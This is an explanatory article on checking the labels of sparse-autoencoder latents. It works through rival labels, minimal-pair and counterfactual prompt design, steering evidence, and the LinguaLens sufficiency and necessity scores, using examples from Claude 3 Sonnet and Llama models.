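# Testing what a sparse autoencoder latent represents with hand-written prompts and minimal pairs

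## What a label for a dictionary latent claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal states of another network, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, which many papers call a "feature". Some latents seem to track things a person would recognise, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code, and researchers give each of these a short description, the label. They usually write the label after looking at the texts on which the latent is most active, so it is a guess from a small and selected sample. To test the guess, they write new texts on which the latent should activate differently depending on whether the label is correct, run those texts through the model, and measure the latent's activation.

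### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation vector. This vector also depends on the tokens before it, so "bank" gets a different vector after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans.

Single entries in the vector are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They looked for directions in the space of activation vectors instead, and allowed many more directions than the vector has entries. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same at a much larger scale on Claude 3 Sonnet,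 a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector at one token, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are weights and an offset that the SAE learns for latent $i$, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero (other SAEs handle this cut-off differently). $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activation at that token. For example, if $b_i$ is −5 and $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is 7, the activation is 2. If $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is 4 instead, the sum is −1, so ReLU sets the activation to 0. A latent fires when its activation exceeds a threshold that the tester has stated.

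The decoder rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is latent $i$'s direction, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training penalises both the difference between $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ and the activity of the latents, so most latents are zero on most tokens. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. In all three of their SAEs, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is outside what any latent's label could describe.

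### Writing a label from examples

Training gives each latent an index number but no label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical way to label latents. They run the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record every activation. For each latent, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active, mark the active tokens, and note how strong the activations are. They then ask a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for a short description of the pattern. In one of their illustrations, the excerpts contain phrases like "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. They put the cost at $200 per million latents.

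The label depends on which excerpts are chosen. These are usually the top-activating examples, the corpus texts on which the latent's activation is highest. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from these alone tend to be concise, specific, and accurate about the examples, but miss much of what the latent does at lower activations. Drawing excerpts evenly from ten bands of activation strength made some labels too broad to mean much.

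A second problem with top-activating examples is that the latent fired on all of them. Without texts on which it did not fire, a reader cannot tell whether a label is too broad. Adding more top-activating examples does not fix this.

### The predictions in a label

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes/no classifier that should let a reader decide whether the latent fires on a given text. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues call a description a hypothesis about the latent's behaviour in their 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Bricken and colleagues took a similar view in 2023, saying that a good description should hold up on a diverse set of texts, possibly including artificial ones written to test it.

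Bricken and colleagues labelled one latent in a one-layer model "text in Arabic script". If that label is right, the latent should fire on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, but not on Russian or on an English article about Arabic grammar. It should still fire if a recipe in Arabic is replaced with a legal notice in Arabic, but not if the recipe is spelled in Latin letters. If the right label were "the Arabic language", the latent should instead fire on the recipe in Latin letters and not on Farsi.

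Whether the concept is present when a latent fires is a separate question from whether the latent fires when the concept is present. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active, rising to 98% at the stronger activations. The label is therefore usually right when the latent is active, and nearly always right when it is strongly active. However, the latent does not fire on all Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues found five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the" on which the latent was inactive, and a different Arabic-script latent was active on exactly those tokens.

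Few labels specify any of this. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents labelled by human experts and found that the labels averaged just under three words. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 latents across 18 layers of two models, though the experts' notes record that some of these were active in algebra, others in scientific text, and others across several languages. Label sharing is probably less common among latents in general, because this collection came from a study of a few grammatical tasks, in which plural nouns were bound to be common. Still, testers cannot tell from a three-word label which changes to a text should matter. They have to decide that before writing any prompts, and two testers may decide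 differently.

### Three labels for one list

A rival label is another description that fits the same top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues publish examples for a latent they label "transit infrastructure". Five of the excerpts, in paraphrase:

- Every train line has to cross one particular bridge, a choke point.
- The underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco is a choke point too.
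- People trying to leave are on the approaches to bridges and tunnels.
- A plan to continue north across an aqueduct towards Wrexham came to nothing.
- The Transbay Tube, a rail tunnel under San Francisco Bay, needs a lot of attention.

The published label fits. So does a label about words: "a noun for a crossing, such as bridge, tunnel, tube or aqueduct". So does one about a topic, "transport networks and how they run". And so does an abstract one, "a way across or through something that would otherwise block movement". Another sentence about a crowded bridge would be no help, because all three labels imply that the latent fires on it. These sentences would help:

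| Text | Word label | Topic label | Abstract label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The song reaches its bridge after the second chorus. | fires | silent | silent |
| The number 12 bus will run every ten minutes from Monday. | silent | fires | silent |
| The mouse got into the kitchen through a gap in the skirting board. | silent | silent | fires |

The song prompt distinguishes the word label from the topic label, the bus prompt the topic label from the abstract one, and the mouse prompt the abstract label from the word label. If a latent fired on two of the three prompts, that would be evidence against all three labels as written.

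The abstract label is more plausible than it looks. Templeton and colleagues report that the latent also fires on trains, ferries and wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. The label "public transport" doesn't easily cover wormholes or through-holes. But trains fit the topic label better than the abstract one, and Templeton and colleagues doubt that very weak activations mean much. The latent happened to fire on these texts, and nobody chose them to distinguish between the labels.

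*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where short prompts separated two labels for the same latent. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents and their labels, described a latent in the model Qwen3-4B as detecting English negative contractions in "n't". That label implies that the latent fires on "won't" and "don't", but it had zero activation on both. Han and colleagues' replacement label covers only the ending of "can't", and they add that the latent occasionally fires elsewhere. A latent in Gemma-2-2B fired on locking constructs in Python, C++ and Java code but not on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door, which rules out the word "lock" as the explanation.

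Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples. They raise the grade to moderate if the label leads to correct predictions on unseen texts, both where the latent should fire and where it should not. For stronger support, they also require difficult negative cases, counterexamples, and a label that distinguishes the latent from similar ones. McCann's figures suggest that many labels that meet all the other requirements would fail this last one.

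### Where the pairs come from

Linguists used minimal pairs to separate hypotheses long before language models existed. In phonology, the study of the sound systems of languages, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and mean different things. Swapping *b* for *p* turns "pat" into "bat", which shows that English treats the two sounds as separate units. If only the length of the vowel in "seat" changes, an English speaker still hears the same word. Mid-twentieth-century phonologists used such substitutions to work out the sounds of languages they did not know.

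In the later 2010s, researchers began testing language models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Warstadt and colleagues built a large test suite of such pairs, *BLiMP* (2019), with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs that cover 12 kinds of grammatical phenomenon. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Craig explored that grocery store" against "Craig explored that grocery stores". The model scores a point if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Templates generated the sentences automatically, and according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), the results often lacked structural variety and had implausible meanings.

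*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applied a related idea to other language tasks. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to one original test input, each with its own correct answer, and a model passes only if it gets every one right. Contrast sets are meant to show where a model's answers change, which a random sample of test questions shows poorly.

Both methods compare the model's output with a known answer. A test of a latent instead compares an internal activation with the answer expected from the label, so a wrong result counts first against the label rather than against the model, as it would on a BLiMP pair.

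### What fires a latent and what it does to the output

A bare label such as "war" could mean that the latent fires on text about war or that it makes the model write about war. Written prompts test the first claim directly. The usual evidence for the second is steering, in which researchers add the latent's direction to the activation vectors while the model runs, or subtract it, and compare the text the model produces.

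The text that activates a latent and the latent's effect on the model's output can suggest different labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a latent that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. Combining these observations, they read the latent as promoting "war" in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They also compared ways of writing labels over thousands of latents and neurons. Labels based on top-activating examples were generally better at predicting which sentences would activate the latent, while labels based on the words a latent makes more likely were better when a judge model had to match them to steered text. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30%, and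 combining both kinds of information worked best.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separately score what activates a latent and what steering with it does. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens its direction promotes most when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on that list. The output score measures how far steering raises the probability of tokens on the list. One latent, whose list consists of forms of "primary", scored 0.82 on input and almost 0 on output. Steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another, whose list consists of forms of "hair", scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In random samples from every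 layer of two Gemma-2 models, latents rarely scored high on both. Input scores were high in the early layers and output scores were high in the late ones.

An input score of 0 means that the tokens the "hair" latent fires on are not words for hair, not that it fires at random. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation and activates in contexts where such words are likely to come next. If the "hair" latent works the same way, a tester who writes sentences containing "hair" and checks the activation on that word may see none and reject a label that correctly describes the latent's effect on the output.

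The mismatch matters when choosing latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to find those that cause it. Arad and colleagues got steering results two to three times better by discarding latents with low output scores.

Steering also has limits as evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a three-number example in which an edit changes the output through a coordinate that is inactive when the model runs normally. The edit succeeds without showing how the unedited model gets its answer. A successful edit can also be consistent with several rival labels. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the transit latent to five times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. That result fits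 "transit infrastructure", the word label, the topic label and the abstract label equally well.

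## Two latents in Claude 3 Sonnet tested with written prompts

Templeton and colleagues wrote prompts to separate possible labels for two latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, which nobody did for the transit latent. They chose the two from latents that activate on computer code, because a programmer can say precisely whether a line of code is correct or what a function computes. It is much harder to say whether a sentence is about inner conflict, the label of another latent in the same report. Both latents come from the smallest of the three dictionaries, which has about a million entries. Latent 1M/1013764 seems to track errors in code, and latent 1M/697189 seems to track functions that add.

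### From one bug to "code error"

The first prompt is a session in the Python interpreter, which runs code as the user types it and prints the result. After the usual version banner, the user defines a function and calls it:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The call fails because no variable is named "rihgt". Latent 1M/1013764 fires almost continuously once the misspelled variable appears. The label "errors in code" would explain this, but so would several others, and Templeton and colleagues considered three of them.

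The latent also fired on the same function with the same misspelling in C and in Scheme, a language with very different syntax, where the faulty line is `(+ left rihgt)`. It therefore doesn't respond only to errors in Python.

To test whether the latent responds to typos of any kind, the researchers put the same misspelling into an English request for directions ("turn rihgt, and walk three more blocks"), and the latent did not fire.

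The label "typos in code" still fitted all four results, so they tested it on two pieces of faulty code with no spelling mistakes. One was `1 / 0`, and the other set *n* to −1 in a call to a function that prints a message *n* times. The latent fired on both, which typos cannot explain.

The procedure is to list the labels that fit every result so far, write a text for which two of them imply different activations, drop the one that doesn't match the result, and look for new labels that also fit all the results. Language models can now run this procedure themselves. After the tests in C and Scheme, trying the same typo in Java would not have distinguished between the remaining labels.

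They then read corpus texts that activate the latent. These included array overflows, division by zero, a string added to an integer, a string passed to a function that expects an integer, a write to a null pointer (which points to no usable memory), assertions of false statements such as `1==2`, and programs that exit with an error code. They concluded that the latent represents "a broad variety of errors in code". In a footnote, they added that they had not shown that it covers all such errors, and that they suspected many latents represent different kinds of code error.

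The footnote is reasonable, but it makes the label hard to refute. If the latent covers only some errors, it can be inactive on any particular error without contradicting the label. Only activation on text without an error could count against the label, and the English prompt is the only published one that tests for this.

### The evidence for "code error"

The report prints six prompts for this latent. The latent fired on five and did not fire on one, all as its label implies. Templeton and colleagues also mention "a number of other examples" without giving the number or showing the rest, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them went against the label. The figures show activation by highlighting tokens and give no numerical values. The figures also leave out the latent's response to the corrected function, with "right" spelled properly, which would be the most natural comparison for the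 first prompt. The latent did not fire on the code before the misspelling, which partly makes up for this.

Without activation values for the six prompts, a reader cannot tell which of them produced large activations. This matters because a label may fit only a latent's largest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Templeton and colleagues' own scoring rates a median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent as irrelevant to the bridge. A reply to the post considers whether "code error" also fits only the largest activations, and the latent does something else at lower ones. Templeton and colleagues think large activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

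Still, the written prompts provide evidence that the corpus examples could not. At least four of the eight top examples that Templeton and colleagues publish contain names that refer to failure, such as `thisFunctionCrashes`, `hahahaICrash` and `notAValidPythonModule`. Judging from these examples alone, "words about crashing or invalid code" would be a good label. None of the written prompts contains such a word, but the latent still fired.

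### Rival labels that remain

**Surprising tokens in code.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the surprisal of the token that actually comes next is

$$s(t) = -\log_2 p(t \mid \text{text before } t)$$

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. A misspelled variable is surprising, and a zero after a division sign and a negative number of repetitions probably are too. The English typo is also surprising, so this label fits all six prompts only if it includes the words "in code".

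Errors and surprise also tend to occur together outside these prompts. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) compared buggy code with its fixes in ten Java projects and found that the buggy code tends to be more surprising to a statistical language model. Inspecting the most surprising lines found bugs about as efficiently as using some well-known bug-finding tools. A latent that tracked only surprise in code would therefore look a lot like an error latent on ordinary text.

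There is some evidence that such latents exist. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the model Gemma-2-2b for latents that predict whether its solutions to basic Python problems will pass their tests. They describe the best predictor of failure as an anomaly detector rather than a check on validity. It also responds to foreign-language tokens. But I would not give this comparison much weight in interpreting Claude's latent.

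Tahimic and Cheng measured their latent before the model had written any code, so it cannot have been responding to a bug in the text. They inferred what it detects largely from the tokens it promotes. The latent separates failures from successes only weakly, since a randomly chosen failure has a higher activation than a randomly chosen success about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

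The latent might represent that an error message is likely to come next, rather than the mistake itself. The Python and Scheme prompts are interactive sessions, and the C prompt is a terminal session that ends with a command to compile the program, so an error message is a likely continuation of each.

The steering results fit the label "errors in code" well. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent to three times its maximum on the corrected function, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on the faulty one, the model gave the answer 3, as if the bug were not there. With an extra `>>>` at the end of the prompt, the negative clamp made the model rewrite the function with the spelling corrected. That fits "errors in code" better, because suppressing a latent that only promoted error messages would not obviously lead to a repair. Templeton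 and colleagues note, though, that the rewriting is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

One of the six prompts also counts slightly against the error-message label. In Python, calling that function with −1 repetitions prints nothing and raises no error. The latent still fired, though the model may have wrongly predicted a message.

The pairs below are proposals, and no published test has used them. Each row has two texts that differ in one respect.

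| Rival label | Proposed pair | "Errors in code" implies | The rival implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising tokens in code | `def add(left, rihgt): return left + rihgt`, and the same line with "right" in both places | silent on both | fires on the first |
| Surprising tokens in code | `x + 4` after `x = "3"`, and `x + 4` after `x = 3` | fires on the first | similar on both, if surprisal is similar |
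| Text before an error message | `raise ValueError("n is too large")`, and `print("n is too large")` | silent on both | fires on the first |

In the first row, the misspelling is consistent, so the code runs. The tester should read the activation where "rihgt" first appears, because the model will assign the word a higher probability the second time. The error in the second row is adding a string to an integer, which is one of the errors Templeton and colleagues found in the corpus. The last line is the same in both texts, but the tester still has to measure its surprisal, since the model may assign `+ 4` a lower probability after a string. In the third row, `raise` produces an error message, as the code's author intended.

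The third pair might contradict the label, because one of the top eight corpus examples contains `exit 1`, which is the standard way for a script to report failure and not a mistake in the code. If the latent also fires on `raise`, "failure of a program" would be a better label than "errors in code".

### The addition latent

Latent 1M/697189 activates on the names of functions that add numbers. The test programs name their functions `foo`, `goo` and `bar`, placeholders that give no hint of what the functions do. In the first pair, `bar` adds its two inputs in one program and multiplies them in the other, and the latent activates on "bar" only in the program that adds.

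A much simpler label fits this result: "the name of a function with a plus sign in its body". The second pair tests that. One of its two programs is:

```
def foo(x, y):
    return x + y
def goo(x, y):
    return x * y
def bar(x, y):
    return foo(x, y)
tmp = bar(1, 2)
```

The other program is identical except that `bar` returns `goo(x, y)`. The latent fires when `bar` calls `foo` but not when it calls `goo`.

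The body of `bar` has no plus sign in either program, so a latent that responded only to the function's own text would fire on neither. Both programs have a plus sign in the definition of `foo`, so a latent that responded to any earlier plus sign would fire on both. A latent for the word "foo" would fit this pair but not the first one, in which `bar` does the addition itself. To fit both pairs, the latent has to depend on what the called function does.

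This is a stronger test than any of the six prompts for the code error latent because the two programs differ in only one word, and the label implies that the latent should be inactive on one of them. The published evidence is only two pairs, with no numbers and no examples of failures.

In all of these programs, addition and the `+` operator appear together, so the latent might instead represent "a function whose result comes from a plus sign, directly or through another function". Two more proposed pairs would test this. In the first pair, `bar` returns `x - (-y)` or `x - y`. Since `x - (-y)` adds without a plus sign, a latent for addition should fire on it, while a latent for the plus sign should fire on neither version. In the second pair, `bar` declares its inputs as integers or as strings, and the body is `return x + y` in both. Python joins strings with `+`, so a latent for numerical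 addition should fire only on the integer version. The declaration has to come before the body because the model's activation at a token cannot depend on later text.

Templeton and colleagues also checked that the model uses the latent. When the model was working out the result of code with an addition function, this latent was among the ten with the largest estimated contribution to the output. They also clamped the latent to five times its maximum activation on a program in which `foo` multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that `foo` returns the sum of its inputs. Inputs of 2 and 2 would not have distinguished addition from multiplication, since both give 4.

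### Other latents, and labels that failed

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used corpus texts rather than hand-written prompts to decide between competing labels. Their one-layer model had three latents for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. One seemed to prefer letters and another digits, but there was no obvious rule for the third. One clue was that it responded to `ICAgICAg`, which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded the top-activating examples for each latent, only the third latent's examples contained stretches of ordinary text characters. It would be easy to add a written test that encodes an English sentence and the same number of random bytes, then compares the activations.

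Written texts can also be evidence against a label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, because they had no access to Claude's internals. One latent labeled "references to coffee" fired on the word "coffin" in their sample text, so it seems to respond to the letters "coff". Steering supported this interpretation. When they suppressed the latent, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

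Another latent had the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". Ronge and colleagues wrote a passage that mentioned exposure to loud noise, exposure to new ideas and a camera's exposure setting, and the latent fired on all three. The word "exposure" explains these results better than the label does.

A language model wrote both of these labels, whereas Templeton and colleagues picked their two latents out of a million and studied them by hand. Ronge and colleagues also chose their cases, and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Neither study therefore shows how often a label passes this kind of test.

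## Building pairs of texts that differ in one attribute

The two programs that tested the addition latent differed in a single word, so any difference in activation had to come from that word. Ordinary sentences can rarely be edited this cleanly, because changing what a sentence means usually also changes its length, tone or vocabulary, and an SAE may have latents for each of those. Most of the work in building a pair is finding and removing these side effects.

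### What has to stay the same

The tester first writes a definition of the label that someone could apply to a sentence. For a latent labelled "apologies", the definition might be that the speaker accepts responsibility for something and expresses regret about it. The tester then lists everything else that might affect the activation.

| Hold fixed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Length | If the tester takes the highest activation anywhere in the text, a longer text has more chances to produce a high one. |
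| Token position | Some latents fire mainly near the start of a text, so the words under test should sit at the same place in both. |
| Topic | A latent for family life fires on a family apology and not on a road report. |
| Register | Apologies are often informal, so a latent for casual speech can look like an apology latent. |
| Rare words | They are surprising to the model, and the tokenizer may split them into several pieces. |
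| Punctuation | Exclamation marks and capitals can have latents of their own. |

The label determines what belongs on the list. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that the controls have to preserve whatever should not matter if the claim is true. For example, a latent for a grammatical category should keep responding when the tester swaps the words, but a latent for a particular word need not.

*BLiMP* and similar published sets are a convenient source of pairs. However, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), which used existing sets to cover 150 phenomena, warns that some pairs may differ in more than the phenomenon they are meant to isolate.

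### One pair in five drafts

Here is how a pair for the label "apologies" might develop. The sentences are illustrations, and nobody has run them on a latent.

| Draft | Apology | No apology | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'm SO sorry, I was horrible to your mum last night!! | The council will resurface the road in March. | Nearly everything |
| 2 | I am sorry I upset your mother last night. | I met your mother last night. | Length, an unkind act, the word "sorry" |
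| 3 | I am sorry I upset your mother last night. | I am glad I upset your mother last night. | The word "sorry", the speaker's mood, how odd the sentence is |
| 4 | I am sorry I upset your mother last night. | I am sorry you upset your mother last night. | Who did the upsetting, but only after "sorry" |
| 5 | I upset your mother last night, and I am sorry. | You upset your mother last night, and I am sorry. | Who did the upsetting |

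Draft 2 removes the differences in topic, register and punctuation. Its texts still differ in length, and only one describes hurting somebody, so a latent for unkindness would pass the test. Draft 3 puts the same unkind act in both sentences and makes them equally long. But removing the apology also removes the word "sorry", and the second sentence is more surprising, because being glad to have upset someone's mother is a strange thing to say.

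Draft 4 keeps "sorry" in both sentences. The one with "you" expresses regret, or perhaps reproach, about what somebody else did, so it isn't an apology.

Its less obvious fault is that the two sentences are identical up to and including "sorry". Later text cannot affect the activation there, so every latent has the same activation on that word in both. A latent that fires on "sorry" only when the speaker is apologising would look like a latent for the word. Draft 5 fixes this by moving the difference to the start of the sentence, so the model has already read who upset the mother when it reaches "sorry".

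Before using the pair, the tester should run both sentences through the model's tokenizer and check that the token lists differ in exactly one place. It also helps to ask someone who hasn't seen the label how the sentences differ. An answer like "one is about me and one is about you" is a rival label for the latent.

Another useful check is a placebo edit, which changes a word that should not matter if the label is correct, such as "mother" to "father" in both sentences. If this moves the activation as much as changing "I" to "you" does, the difference in the original pair is weak evidence that the latent represents apologies.

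Draft 5 doesn't rule out the pronoun as an explanation, since a latent for sentences that begin with "I" would also pass. Neither sentence begins with "I" in the pair "My dog bit your son, and I am sorry" and "A wasp stung your son, and I am sorry". Most people would read the dog sentence as an apology and the wasp sentence as sympathy. This pair also differs in the animal, but neither the pronoun nor the animal explains both results. Several pairs are therefore better evidence when their flaws differ.

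### Taking the concept out and putting it in

A tester can also edit an existing text to make a counterfactual rewrite. Removing the concept from a text on which the latent fires tests whether the concept is necessary for it to fire, and adding the concept to an unrelated text on which the latent is inactive tests whether the concept is enough to make it fire.

A latent labeled "apology" might fire on the corpus example "Your parcel will arrive on Monday. We are sorry for the delay." Replacing the last sentence with "We are aware of the delay" removes the apology and keeps the length, topic and register. If the latent stops firing, it was responding to something in the apology. It may represent something narrower than its label, such as apologies from companies to customers, since such a latent would give the same result.

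To test whether a latent labeled "apologies" fires only on apologies about parcels, the tester could take a recipe and insert "The last edition gave the wrong amount of salt, and we are sorry." If the latent fires on parcel apologies but not here, the label is too broad. The right comparison is the same recipe with "The last edition gave the wrong amount of salt, and we changed it." The original recipe is shorter and doesn't mention a mistake, and either difference could affect the result.

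Removal is better at finding labels that are too narrow, if the tester replaces the concept with a close relative. Suppose a latent labeled "apologies" really represents polite formulas. It would fire on an apology added to the recipe, and on many other apologies, as the label implies. But it would keep firing if the tester changed "We are sorry for the delay" to "We thank you for waiting", which counts against the label.

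A tester who only removes the attribute from texts, or only adds it, will miss a class of wrong labels. Researchers mostly remove it, which is the more natural choice because the corpus supplies texts on which the latent already fires.

### Separating the concept from its cue word

Many concepts usually appear with a particular cue word, so a pair of texts often changes the concept and the word together, as drafts 1 to 3 did. A set of four texts separates the two by covering every combination of concept present or absent and cue word present or absent.

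| | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| **Apology** | I upset your mother last night, and I am sorry. | I upset your mother last night, and I feel awful. |
| **No apology** | You upset your mother last night, and I am sorry. | You upset your mother last night, and I feel awful. |

All four have ten words. Moving between rows changes only the opening pronoun, and moving between columns changes only "am sorry" to "feel awful". Write $a$ for the activation on the last word, with the first subscript 1 if the text contains an apology and the second 1 if it contains "sorry". The effect of the concept is the average over the apology row minus the average over the other row, and the effect of the cue is the same calculation for columns:

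$$\text{concept} = \frac{a_{11}+a_{10}}{2}-\frac{a_{01}+a_{00}}{2}, \qquad \text{cue} = \frac{a_{11}+a_{01}}{2}-\frac{a_{10}+a_{00}}{2}$$

Suppose a latent's activation is 8 on an apology with "sorry", 1 on an apology without it, 7 on a non-apology with "sorry", and 0 on a non-apology without it. The average effect of the concept is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 and the average effect of the cue is 7.5 − 0.5 = 7, so the latent responds mostly to the word. An ordinary pair would have compared only the apology with "sorry" and the non-apology without it, and their difference of 8 looks like strong support for the label "apologies".

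If the latent fires only on the text that apologizes with the word "sorry", then "apologies" and "the word sorry" are both too broad, and a label such as "apologies that use the word sorry" would fit. If it fires on all four texts, it responds to something they share, perhaps family quarrels.

Even with minimal pairs, the tester has to decide what counts as an example of the concept before looking at the activations. Afterwards, it is easy to decide that a text that doesn't fit the hypothesis was never an example. If the concept is apology, for instance, someone might say that "I feel awful" is a confession instead.

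### LinguaLens

The largest published attempt to identify latents with pairs like these comes from researchers mostly at Tsinghua University. *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced their method, then called SAELing, and applied it to 18 phenomena from a linguistics textbook. The phenomena cover phonetics (speech sounds), phonology (sound patterns), morphology (word forms), syntax, semantics, and pragmatics (language use in context). The model was Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE at each of its 32 layers.

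For each phenomenon, the researchers wrote sentences that contain it and two kinds of control. "Minimal pairs" change only the part that carries the phenomenon, even if the result is ungrammatical, so "I like these books" becomes "I like these book". "Counterfactual sentences" must be grammatical, so the same sentence becomes "I like this book". For similes, "Her eyes shine like stars" becomes "Her eyes shine" in one set and "Her eyes look beautiful" in the other.

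The control "these book" adds a grammatical error, so a latent that responds to correct agreement would separate the pair just as well as a latent for plural nouns would. The control "this book" avoids the error but changes two words. Requiring a latent to distinguish the original from both controls is a sensible compromise, but for five of the 18 phenomena, including politeness and transitive verbs, the paper reports scores only for the grammatical controls.

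The published version, *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with 50 pairs for each of 145 phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. It drops phonetics, phonology and the ungrammatical controls. People wrote five pairs by hand for each phenomenon, and language models expanded them to 50. The team then edited the results, and the volunteers who built each language's set reviewed the other.

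Under the instructions, each edit should be as small as possible, keep the meaning nearly unchanged, and leave the sentence grammatical. Some of the printed examples follow these rules well, such as "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse", a pair for the verb "be" as a link between subject and description. Others have ungrammatical controls, despite the rules and the review. The control for "He was able to stabilize the situation" is "He was able to stable the situation", and one control for known information is "Have you seen blue notebook anywhere?" These two pairs therefore differ in grammaticality as well as in the phenomenon being tested.

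#### The scores

For a latent $k$, let $s^+$ be the sentence with the phenomenon and $s^-$ the rewrite without it. The latent is on, $Z = 1$, if its activation reaches a threshold, and off otherwise. LinguaLens defines two proportions:

$$\mathrm{PS}_k = \Pr[Z(s^+)=1 \mid Z(s^-)=0], \qquad \mathrm{PN}_k = \Pr[Z(s^-)=0 \mid Z(s^+)=1]$$

PS, the "probability of sufficiency", covers the pairs in which the latent is off without the phenomenon, and gives the share in which it is on with it. PN, the "probability of necessity", covers the pairs in which the latent is on with the phenomenon, and gives the share in which it is off without it. The combined score, Feature Representation Confidence (FRC), is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

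$$\mathrm{FRC}_k = \frac{2\,\mathrm{PS}_k\,\mathrm{PN}_k}{\mathrm{PS}_k+\mathrm{PN}_k}$$

Suppose that out of 50 pairs, a latent is on only for the original sentence $s^+$ in 36, on for both sentences in 4, off for both in 9, and on only for the rewrite $s^-$ in 1. The latent is off for 45 rewrites and on for the originals of 36 of them, so PS is 36/45 = 0.80. It is on for 40 originals and off for the rewrites of 36 of them, so PN is 36/40 = 0.90. FRC is about 0.85.

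PS measures sufficiency only in a narrow sense. Writers are instructed to make each $s^-$ by removing the phenomenon from an $s^+$, and both scores come from these pairs. PS therefore describes what happens when the phenomenon is put back into the sentence it came from. It doesn't measure whether adding the phenomenon to an unrelated text would turn the latent on.

The published version sets the threshold to the median of the latent's activations over the full corpus. A typical latent is inactive on most texts, so its median would be zero, and every sentence would count as "on". The reported scores are not consistent with that, so the actual calculation presumably differed from the description.

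#### The results

In the 18-phenomenon version, eight of the chosen latents had an FRC of 100 on a scale of 0 to 100, including those for past tense, the genitive and causality. Nine others scored between 92.2 and 99.4. The metaphor latent scored lowest, at 81.6, mainly because it did not activate on nearly a third of the metaphors. Jing and colleagues suggest that the model may process metaphor with mechanisms too complex for one latent to capture.

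The scores in the larger version are lower. The mean FRC for each language and category, taken over up to three latents per phenomenon, ranges from 0.64 for Chinese morphology to 0.86 for Chinese syntax. The English categories lie between 0.75 and 0.82. The two versions used different phenomena and different pairs, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the stricter sampling.

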